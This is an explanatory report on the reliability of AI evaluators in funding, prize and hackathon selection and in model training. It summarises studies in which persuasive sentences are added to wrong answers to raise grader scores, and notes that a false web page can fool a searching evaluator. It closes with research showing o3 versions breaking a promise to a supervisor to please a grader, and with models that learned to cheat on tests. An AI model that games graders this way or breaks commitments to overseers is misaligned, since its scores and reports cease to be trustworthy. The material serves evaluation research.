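Rubrics like these probably reduce the reward for vague, elegant prose, though neither team tested this by rewriting applications in a different style. They also increase the reward for specific claims, which applicants can invent as easily as vague ones. An honest applicant would lose points if an AI assistant changed "I worked in a laboratory in Ohio last summer" to "I have pursued diverse research opportunities", while an applicant who invented specific details would still get those points.

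### Start-up competitions and social innovation prizes

Few organisers have published measurements of AI screening of prize entries. The most detailed account of a single competition is *Enhancing Selection of Climate Tech Startups with AI* (Turliuk, Sevilla and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o scored 57 entries to the ClimaTech Great Global Innovation Challenge on climate impact, creativity, feasibility and team, and the organisers sent the top 36 to human judges. The organisers had posted the AI prompts online in advance, so entrants could tailor their answers to them.

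The judges didn't see the AI's scores. Across the 36 start-ups, the AI's rankings and the judges' had a correlation of 0.47. This is well above Gemma's agreement with British grant reviewers, even though the AI had already removed the entries it rated lowest, which usually lowers a correlation. The AI scored the start-ups higher on average, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with the judges' 3.4, and its scores were closer together.

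All four finalists came from the AI's top nine. Choosing four of the 36 entries at random would produce that result only about 0.2% of the time, but the AI's score made up a quarter of the total used to pick the finalists. Nobody reviewed the 21 rejected entries, and nobody has reported how the start-ups did later, so the result doesn't show that the AI found the best companies.

Another difference is that the AI read the text of the application form, while the judges read the slide decks. One start-up left its team out of the slides but described it in the form. The AI ranked it in the top five and the judges in the bottom five. In another case, the judges doubted that a product could scale and scored its feasibility below 2, while the AI gave it a higher feasibility score and ranked it in the top 15. Turliuk and colleagues report that the AI tended to be more optimistic about feasibility,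 perhaps because it had only the founders' description.

MIT Solve, which runs annual prize challenges for social innovation, has used AI on a much larger scale. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025 and halved its screening time, according to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. The tool estimated each entry's chance of passing the first round, then passed the entry, failed it or sent it to a person.

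MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff audited 80 of the tool's pass-or-fail decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the AI had passed an entry that staff would have failed. This mistake is safer than rejecting a good entry because human reviewers later see the entries that pass. The published figures don't include the number of rejections among the 80, so they aren't enough to work out how often the tool rejects a good entry.

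The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. When the AI and people both failed an entry, reviewers found at least one of the AI's reasons wrong 53% of the time, most often about the entry's fit to the challenge or its use of technology. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Pooja Wagh and Hala Hanna of MIT Solve write that AI was most reliable for basic eligibility and alignment with funding priorities, such as whether a proposal included the required elements. A model can confirm that an entry has a section on results without verifying that the results are real.

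An AI's wrong reasons matter because people tend to follow them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge. They randomly assigned screeners to get no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference.

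A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those without it, but that written reasons didn't improve their decisions further. The reasons may also have led screeners to reject more entries that were unconventional and had high potential. Purdue's coordinator could compare each score with quotations, which may make a bad reason easier to spot, but nobody has tested this.

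### Hackathons and advertising awards

Hackathon teams build software in a few days, so an AI evaluator can examine their code instead of relying on a description. *How we built an AI hackathon judge*, by the hackathon platform Devfolio, describes a tool that searches each team's code for support for the claims in its pitch and cites the file and line. In one example, which Devfolio assembled from real cases, a team claimed to keep each customer's data separate. The code checked only that a user had logged in, so the tool cut the technical score from 8 to 5.

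A well-written pitch gives Devfolio's tool more claims to check, so good writing alone should help less. Devfolio acknowledges that copied work and trivial code that looks impressive are still hard to detect. It doesn't report how often the tool was right or how often human judges agreed with it.

At another Devfolio event, AI agents judged a hackathon with 685 submissions. Devfolio concluded in *The Synthesis* that AI judging works when entrants can see the rubric, because they then feel the judging is fair. But a visible rubric also shows entrants which claims to make, and this is harmless only if someone checks those claims.

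Joshi, Ohrt and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Hackathons?*, set out to compare five AI judges' choices with the winners people had picked, using 2,222 projects from nine hackathons. Their data include the README files in which teams describe their own software, so agreement with the human choices wouldn't show that a model had checked whether the software worked. No organiser appears to have published a test of whether losing entries would win if rewritten in better prose.

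Persuasive false claims can also mislead human juries. In June 2025, the advertising festival Cannes Lions (2025) announced the withdrawal of a Grand Prix in its data category. The jury had relied on a film in which the winning agency used AI-generated and manipulated footage to simulate real events and campaign results.

Cannes Lions now requires entrants to name verified sources for their claims and has added manual and AI-supported checks. Entries fell 25% in 2026, to 20,050, according to Marketing Magazine's *Cannes Lions 2026 Entries Fall 25%* (2026). The new rules may have put off agencies with inflated results, but the extra paperwork could also have discouraged honest ones.

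D&AD, which runs rival awards, will follow from 2027. Under its *Integrity policy*, D&AD may use AI tools to look for fabricated media and assess claims about a campaign's results. If a tool flags an entry, D&AD will make further checks and let the entrant supply more evidence before deciding.

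## Persuasive wording added to wrong answers

Experts can disagree about whether a research project deserves funding, and a sentence in an application that sounds like rhetoric may carry information, such as a hardship that can be relevant to a college's admissions decision. These problems are mostly absent in mathematics. A solution that multiplies 40 by 5 and gets 205 is wrong however hard its author worked, so an evaluator that raises its score because of a plea or a compliment has made a mistake.

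In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran this test with seven persuasion techniques and 14 AI evaluators. Persuasion raised the scores of wrong solutions by as much as 8% among the four main evaluators, but the average effect was much smaller, and some techniques tended to lower scores.

### One sentence in front of a wrong solution

In the paper's example, the question is how many minutes a worker called Charisma has walked. The proposed solution multiplies 40 minutes a day by 5 days and gets 205 instead of 200. The evaluator scored this 2.6 out of 5. The researchers then put one sentence before the same solution, saying that the approach followed patterns the evaluator had "previously validated as correct". The score rose to 3.1, although the prompt contained no earlier judgements. This 19% increase was far larger than the technique usually achieved.

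The team took up to 100 questions from each of five mathematics benchmarks and 40 contest problems from a sixth, AMC. They told GPT-4o to write solutions with arithmetic mistakes, faulty reasoning or misused notation, and not to hint at these errors.

The evaluators gave each solution a single score from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, so a clear solution with the wrong answer could fairly earn some points. Human reviewers checked that the reasoning was coherent and easy to follow, but they didn't label the solutions as right or wrong, so a few may have been better than intended. But the extra sentence didn't change the mathematics, so it shouldn't have affected the score.

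### Which techniques worked

Hwang and colleagues report the main results for four evaluators: Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each evaluator was tested on six benchmarks, so there are 24 cases for each technique. They give the average change only for cases where the score rose. The last column shows the average of the published results for all 24 cases.

| Technique | What the added sentence tells the evaluator | Cases where the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all cases |
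|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved solutions like this before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | I made an effort, so please respond fairly | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model like you would agree | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked this | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Someone as perceptive as you will see the logic | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
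| Majority | 93% of people agree with this | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | This has flaws, but I did my best | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

The average change across all seven techniques is about 1%, or 0.04 points on the five-point scale. The 8% comes from a single case, in which the consistency sentence raised the average score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on the AMC problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Some smaller models raised their scores more. Llama 3.2 1B gave AMC solutions scores that were 53% higher when it was told that an expert had checked them.

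Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the evaluators are vulnerable, and at least one technique did work on each of them. But GPT-4o raised its scores in only 14 of 42 cases, and the scores it gave fell by 0.7% on average. Telling GPT-4o that 93% of people agreed with a solution lowered its scores on all six benchmarks.

Three of the techniques also add factual claims that the researchers made up, namely an expert's approval, a survey result and an earlier verdict. An evaluator that accepts these claims has failed to check something, much like a fellowship evaluator that gives credit for an invented summer in a laboratory. Flattery is closer to pure presentation, and it added only 0.4%.

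The experiment did not test a neutral sentence of similar length, so some of the changes may come from adding any sentence at all. This matters most for the smallest effects. When the team scored the original solutions three times with GPT-4o, a benchmark's average score had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.03 points, so a 1% change is close to the noise.

### Pity mostly backfired

Appeals to pity raised scores in five of six cases with Qwen 2.5 14B, but in only one case each with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Qwen 2.5 72B lowered its scores on every benchmark, by 0.6% to 3.0%.

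All five of the pity sentences also admit to faults, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that emotional appeals don't work on AI evaluators. One sentence concedes that the solution "may not be flawless", and another mentions "some imperfections". Such admissions give a grader a reason to look harder for mistakes, or to take the author's word that there are some. The sentences also contain little that is moving apart from references to limited resources and a sincere effort.

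### How big is 8%?

Hwang and colleagues scored only wrong solutions, so their experiment can't show how the effect of persuasion compares with that of being correct. In the 8% case, persuasion raised the average score by 0.31 points, from 3.88 to 4.19. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had given correct solutions the full 5 points, persuasion would have closed 28% of the 1.12-point gap between wrong and correct solutions. If correct solutions had averaged 4.5, it would have closed half the gap. Wrong solutions with persuasive wording would outscore correct ones without it, on average, only if the correct ones averaged below 4.19.

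The reciprocity sentence produced GPT-4o's largest increase, 4.2%, raising its average score on one benchmark from 3.16 to 3.30. That would close about 7% of the gap to full marks.

The evaluators' failure to penalise errors was a bigger problem than their response to persuasion. Without persuasion, the four main evaluators gave these wrong solutions average scores of 2.6 to 4.4, depending on the evaluator and the benchmark. The team also tested o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It gave the AMC solutions an average of 1.57, compared with GPT-4o's 3.06, and the most effective persuasion technique raised o4-mini's average by only 0.07 points. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, six of the seven techniques lowered o4-mini's scores, one of them by 18%. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini would have lowered the scores of wrong solutions many times more than persuasion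 raised them.

Hwang and colleagues describe reversals in a separate experiment, where Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. Solution A won 36% of the comparisons, B won 41% and the rest were ties. When the researchers added a sentence appealing to consistency to A, it won 42% and B won 40.5%. Appeals to authority and to identity also put A slightly ahead. Most of A's gains came from comparisons that had been ties, not ones B had won. The researchers say that persuasion overturned correct rankings, but they never established which solution was better. The results therefore show that wording affected the verdicts, but not whether a worse solution beat a better one.

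### Larger models, two techniques at once, and warnings

Hwang and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the consistency sentence raised scores by an average of 8.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model, 7.9% with the 7-billion, 2.4% with the 14-billion and 4.0% with the 72-billion.

Resistance to persuasion isn't always a sign of good judgement either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on hard legal questions from real cases. The smaller models that were hard to persuade seemed to have trouble weighing the competing arguments, while the larger ones seemed to have formed their own view of the question. Two evaluators that are equally hard to persuade could therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

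Combining techniques was more effective than using one. With Qwen 2.5 14B, consistency and identity together raised scores by 7.8% on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects. This was the most effective of 21 possible pairs, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. None of the ten most effective pairs included pity.

The team also tried telling the evaluator to ignore persuasion and judge only the solution. This warning weakened the effects of consistency and pity but not those of identity and reciprocity. Asking the evaluator to reason in writing before scoring tended to strengthen the effects of persuasion, because it often repeated the persuasive sentence in its justification. But the team ran these tests on only one model and one benchmark, where no single technique had changed scores by more than 1.8% even without the warning, so it is hard to measure how well a warning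 works.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

An experiment on questions about images includes the comparison that the mathematics test lacks. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Of the answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. The models saw each answer alone, with an ordinary explanation, and with arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows their average acceptance rates.

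| | No explanation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Right answer | 76.7% | 87.4% |

Adding an explanation to a wrong answer made evaluators 12.7 percentage points more likely to accept it. Without explanations, evaluators were 19.1 points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so adding an explanation had about two-thirds as much effect as being right. On average, evaluators still accepted wrong answers with explanations slightly less often than right answers without them.

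The averages hide a split between models. For seven of the eight smaller models that anyone can download, the explained wrong answers did better than the unexplained right ones, which is a reversal. None of the six commercial models showed one. (The right and wrong answers belonged to different questions, and the wrong ones were probably harder, so this comparison is rougher than it looks.)

Deliberate persuasion raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12.5 points, no more than an ordinary explanation did. Arguments that other models rated as more rhetorical had no greater effect than plainer ones. Generic text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing about the question made evaluators slightly stricter, so extra words alone don't explain the results. To raise acceptance, an explanation had to support the particular answer, which usually means making claims about the picture. Those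 claims can be checked against the picture, which the evaluator had.

Cai and colleagues use two standard measures to ask whether explanations confused the evaluators or merely made them more lenient. If W is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

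strictness = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

For the average rates in the table, discrimination rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The evaluators told right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as before, but they accepted both more readily. Accepting more right answers kept the fall in overall accuracy below two points, so an organisation that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice that the evaluators had become less strict.

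The lower bar does the most harm when only some answers come with explanations, or when the evaluator is supposed to screen out wrong answers. Cai and colleagues tried warning the evaluators and having them answer the question themselves first, but these measures gave limited protection that varied by model.

### Factual errors and bad grammar

Researchers had already found that evaluators could be more forgiving of false statements than of poor writing. In *Style Over Substance* (not the similarly titled study of AI peer reviewers), Wu and Aji (2025) had a model write some answers with factual errors and others that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Crowd workers, experts and language models then compared the answers.

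Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This is closer to a reversal than anything in the mathematics experiment, because it compares factual errors with flaws in presentation. The ungrammatical answers provide the clearer evidence, since a very short answer may leave out facts that the reader needs, and marking it down can be reasonable.

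Wu and Aji proposed scoring qualities such as accuracy separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'. Models apparently detect more errors when they score accuracy separately, but a separate score doesn't help people who don't know the answer and don't look it up.

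### Reasons that leave out the real cause

Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found in *The Silent Judge* (2025) that an AI evaluator's written reasons rarely reveal when something irrelevant has influenced its choice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The researchers labelled the texts as the work of an expert, a person, a language model or an unknown author, or as dating from 1950 or 2025, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

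GPT-4o and Gemini both favoured texts labelled as new over those labelled as old. They also preferred texts attributed to experts, followed by those attributed to other people, language models and unknown authors, in that order. The labels influenced GPT-4o more than Gemini, and affected judgments of creative writing more than judgments of factual answers. The models almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices, and cited the quality of the text instead.

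It can be reasonable to trust an expert's answer to a factual question that one can't check. But an evaluator that does this should state it, so that the person reading its reasons can ask whether the author really is an expert. A date of 1950, by contrast, is no reason to mark down a short story.

This is a problem for organisations that rely on written reasons as a safeguard. If the reasons discuss only the merits of an entry, a screener can't see that a famous name or a confident tone affected the score. Even a model that has to quote the application, as Purdue's did, could quote passages that fit a score influenced by something else. A more reliable check is to remove the suspected influence, run the evaluation again and compare the scores. This takes at least one more run for each influence, and several if the scores vary between runs.

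### What has changed by 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Hwang and colleagues' experiment with the latest models. Those models should be better at finding mistakes in school mathematics, and o4-mini's low scores suggest that this ability would help more than any warning. Tests of other kinds of wording have had mixed results.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the same comparisons to two models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of the older models' verdicts beyond what chance would produce, but at most 6% of the newer models'. The newer models also showed no clear bias towards an answer that most people supposedly preferred. Padding made them less likely to choose an answer, whereas it had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to.

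The newer models reacted to emotional tone and invented citations at least as strongly as the older ones did. To test tone, Lukassen and colleagues used answers that another model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry version adds "for crying out loud" to a calculation of the price of two cars. Both answers in each pair were correct and one was clearer, so the experiment measured the effect of wording, not of factual differences. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to prefer the other answer.

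Typed decision models are a new kind of evaluator that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Emotion counted heavily against an answer here, as pity often did in the mathematics test. Neither result is much evidence of how evaluators would treat a moving story in a scholarship essay, where some feeling is appropriate.

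Typed decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for sorting thousands of applications, but they bring back some of the older weaknesses. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were biased by the order of the answers, and five were also biased by claims about what most people preferred. Beyond the changes expected by chance, such claims changed 6% of the verdicts of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, and 26% and 27% of the verdicts of two decision models built on it.

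Cai and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the stronger models are harder to mislead. When an ordinary explanation was added to the wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of them, while the other four commercial models rejected fewer. However, Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions.

An evaluator that ignores changes in wording can still miss changes in the facts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could detect when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. For each claim, they made some edits that changed only the wording and some small ones that human annotators agreed changed the meaning. The models kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to the meaning. They may have detected more of the changes in meaning than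 this, since some edits may have shifted a model's score too little to change its verdict.

The evaluators were about 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more certain. Suppose a grant applicant has evidence that a method "may improve performance" in one river basin. An evaluator is more likely to object if the applicant writes that the method works in all basins than if the applicant writes that it "substantially and consistently improves performance" in that one.

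## Whether AI evaluators check a source they have been given

An evaluator needs the evidence to tell whether a claim goes beyond it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how well an AI evaluator found errors in summaries of news articles. Without the articles, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and still caught about 85% of the errors, a figure inferred from the published accuracy. On 1,100 other claims, a mid-tier model with the source was 12 percentage points more accurate than a frontier model without it.

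But a supplied source can also stop an evaluator from using evidence it already has. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) showed this with internet standards.

### A replaced standard and three correct answers

The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards and guides as numbered documents called RFCs. A newer RFC can replace an older one or update part of it, and the official index records which. For example, RFC 6312, published in July 2011, contained advice on moving mobile networks to a new system of internet addresses. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later and has the same title and abstract.

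Shah and colleagues took 48 replacements from the index. For each one they asked which document covered the topic on a certain date, and wrote answers of four kinds:

- The fault cites RFC 6312 as of October 2026, which is wrong.
- The control cites RFC 6342 on the same date, which is correct.
- The date control cites RFC 6312 on a date before RFC 6342 existed, which is also correct.
- The decoy comes from a different pair of documents, such as RFC 6810 and RFC 8210. It cites the older one, which the newer one updated but did not replace, so the answer is correct.

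An evaluator that objects to every old citation will fail the date control, and one that objects whenever it sees a newer document on the same subject will fail the decoy. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls.

A catch counted only if the evaluator named the cited document and said that a newer one had replaced it. If any objection had counted, an evaluator could have earned credit for a fault it hadn't identified. Three of the four main evaluators objected to about 40% of the controls, usually over content or relevance, but never claimed that the document was out of date.

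### What a missing entry did

The evaluators received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some conditions they also received one line from an "amendment record" giving the status of the cited document. When that line was correct, each evaluator caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up the document in the record would catch all 48, so this result is weak evidence about the models' judgement.

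The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those old documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 faults with a missing entry were caught. The lookup program would catch none of them.

| Evaluator | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
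| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the record included the "in force" line, every evaluator did worse than with the texts alone, and none caught a fault that it had missed without the line. In 75 of the 77 misses, the evaluator approved the answer without raising any objection. One of the newer documents is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini caught the fault in that case from the texts alone but missed it when the record listed RFC 1142 as in force.

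The results were similar when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the record, although 12 of the 24 deleted entries were the same both times. The evaluators also still made few catches when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was literally true.

When the line was described as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or a warning said that the record omitted some replacements, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the replacements that the record had led them to miss. But false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of the 48 decoys replaced when it had only the texts, none when it had the "in force" record, and 8 again when the warning was added. The record was correct about every decoy, so an evaluator that weighed it against the texts should not have changed its answers about them. The models seem to have switched from trusting the record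 to trusting the texts.

Whether a record is worth supplying therefore depends on how complete it is. If s is the catch rate when the record has the entry, m the rate when the entry is missing and t the rate from the texts alone, the record starts to reduce total catches when the share of missing entries exceeds:

(s − t) / (s − m)

Based on the published counts, that share is about 7% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini, 33% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. These figures don't include the false alarms that a record prevents.

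Keeping the two checks separate may be safer. A program would look up the record while the model read only the texts, and either could flag the answer. The published counts imply that, with half the record missing, this would catch 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini, compared with 25 when Gemini read the record and the texts together. For Gemma, the figure would rise from 23 to 37. The models would still wrongly flag 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys, but the program and the model would give different results for each of those, so a person would know which cases to check.

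### Deference to a record

The answer under review had the same wording in every condition, so the quality of its writing can't explain these results. The models could often detect the fault from the evidence they were given, but one official-looking line stopped them from doing so.

It isn't clear whether the models detected the conflict. In a later, exploratory test, Shah and colleagues added the option to reply that the record disagreed with the evidence. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, so the original reply format accounts for some of its failures to report a conflict. The other three models each chose it for at most three faults. Trusting the record is also fairly sensible when nobody has said it is incomplete.

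The experiment used short abstracts from one collection and four models that are no longer their developers' best. The documents often looked alike, which made replacements easier to spot. When the old and new titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 faults from the texts alone and Claude caught 7. In a collection of contracts or regulations where amendments look nothing like the originals, the evaluator may catch fewer faults to begin with, which would leave less room for that number to fall.

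Evaluators defer to earlier verdicts too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without an added note. The note presented the text as a revision and gave an invented earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

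In a second test, GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 business messages that an older system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore such notes prevented the loss of accuracy in a related test on messages, but didn't reduce the effect of earlier scores in the one scoring task where the team tried it. A funder that accepts resubmissions would do better to remove last year's score from the file than to tell the AI to ignore it.

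### Incomplete registers in a selection file

Nobody appears to have repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with job or grant applications. The closest equivalent would be a list of retracted papers. An applicant's file might contain a journal's retraction notice, while the list given to the evaluator omits that paper and reads "no retraction recorded". An evaluator that behaved as Gemini did would probably give the applicant credit for the paper.

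A missing entry in a register of degrees or publications has the opposite effect, making an honest applicant look dishonest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have invented a degree, and the register omits a tenth of real degrees. It will have no entry for the 20 dishonest applicants or for 98 of the 980 honest ones. If the evaluator treats a missing entry as proof of fraud, about five in six of its accusations will be false. The register is still useful against invented CVs if a missing entry leads to a phone call rather than a rejection.

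*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether AI evaluators could pick out fabricated references among 1,119 entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of the genuine references when it relied on memory, and 43.1% when it could use a tool that checks references against databases. With the tool, it caught 99% of the fabricated ones. *HALLMARK* found that models with database access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database covers only part of the literature.

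If 2% of references were fabricated, only about one in 22 of Sonnet's flags with the tool would be correct. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict with a database entry, and sending other doubtful cases to a person. In their version, a fixed program checks every reference first and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. This version caught 99% of fabrications with 3.7% false alarms, but they developed the program alongside the test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

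### Real citations that do not support the claim

A reference can be genuine and still not support the sentence that cites it. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four evaluators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cited the same passage, but one claimed slightly more than the passage supported. For example, one passage gives the average number of people infected by each Ebola patient as around 1.5 to 2.0, while the overstated claim gives it as exactly 2.0.

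When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, the evaluators scored the overclaim at least as high as the careful claim in 47.2% of cases. They did so in 24.5% of cases when asked whether the passage was strong enough to justify the claim's wording. Almost all of these were ties. Each claim could score only 0 or 1 under the second prompt, and the published averages imply that an evaluator scored the overclaim higher in only about one of 792 comparisons. On this measure, an applicant who exaggerates would therefore rarely beat a careful rival but would often tie with one.

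The evaluators were best at detecting claims that turned an association into a cause, and worse at detecting changes to numbers, dates and degrees of certainty. Wang and colleagues chose passages where a small change in wording matters, so evaluators probably fail less often on ordinary citations.

Different evaluators also set very different standards for support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The checkers judged between about 3% and about 18% of the citations unsupported. On 208 human-labelled pairs, GPT-4o rejected 92% of the unsupported citations but accepted only 46% of the supported ones. A small specialised model rejected 54% of the unsupported citations and accepted 90% of the supported ones. An organisation would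 need to test its checker on human-labelled examples before using the results against an applicant.

### Evaluators that can search

A search tool lets an evaluator look beyond the file. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes an evaluator that first judges an answer from memory and measures its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and judges again with the results. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and leaves the case for a person.

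The researchers set the two uncertainty limits using cases with known answers. For each possible pair of limits, they count the errors among the evaluator's verdicts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its error rate. They then choose the pair that yields the most verdicts while keeping that bound below a target. For example, 10 errors in 100 verdicts give a 95% upper bound of about 16%, which meets a 20% target but not a 15% one. With a 20% target, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of one set of trivia questions without searching.

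The evaluator met its target error rates on four sets of factual questions. But the method assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the limits, and applicants may change what they write once they know how the evaluator works. Trivia answers are also easy to find online, while a search may find nothing about an applicant's summer job in a laboratory.

Web search can help separate references that don't exist from those missing from a database. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automated lookups matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because they didn't reliably distinguish the two. The researchers used a model with web search to re-examine 31,980 citations that the lookups had marked as fabricated or unverifiable. They also treated a wrong year or journal as a clerical error, which is a sensible rule for an applicant's publication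 list too.

*FactReview* (2026) describes an AI peer reviewer that checks a paper's claims against other publications and runs its code to test its results. The reviewer found 76.4% of the known issues in the papers tested, and checking the literature accounted for 14.6 percentage points of that. Unlike hackathon entries, most applications contain no code to run.

Search results can mislead an evaluator, as an incomplete record can. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that 14 models adopted false information from altered web-search results 68% of the time on average. The false results often replaced correct answers the models had given without searching. Some models questioned a result or wrote the right answer in their reasoning but still gave the false one, rarely with a warning. So an applicant could invent a prize and put up a web page announcing it, and the evaluator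 might report that it had confirmed the award.

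## AI evaluators of other models' arguments

If an AI evaluator fails to confirm a prize or a degree, a person can still do so by phone. There may be no such easy check when one language model grades another's proof, computer program or research plan.

Models already grade other models' work at several stages. During training, a developer can have one model score another's answers and use the scores as rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Models also mark answers to benchmark tests and review the work of AI agents after release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the evaluator a grader in all of these roles.

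An AI grader may be less capable than the model it reviews, and a weak grader can see every line of a proof and still be unable to tell whether the proof works. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes this problem in science benchmarks. Its AI auditors looked for solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as repeatedly halving an interval to close in on a number when the question tests mathematical analysis. The auditors missed shortcuts on problems beyond their ability. They also disagreed about what counts as a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

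Training adds another difference from selection, because it can change the model under review to suit its grader.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader:

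gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the leadership favours it

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points.

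The trend also appeared in trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Models that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader more, but the size of the increase varied widely. The gap for one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

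Applicants also write to fit the rubric, but most get one decision and never see their score. A model in training is scored an enormous number of times, and the training process uses every score to adjust how it writes.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

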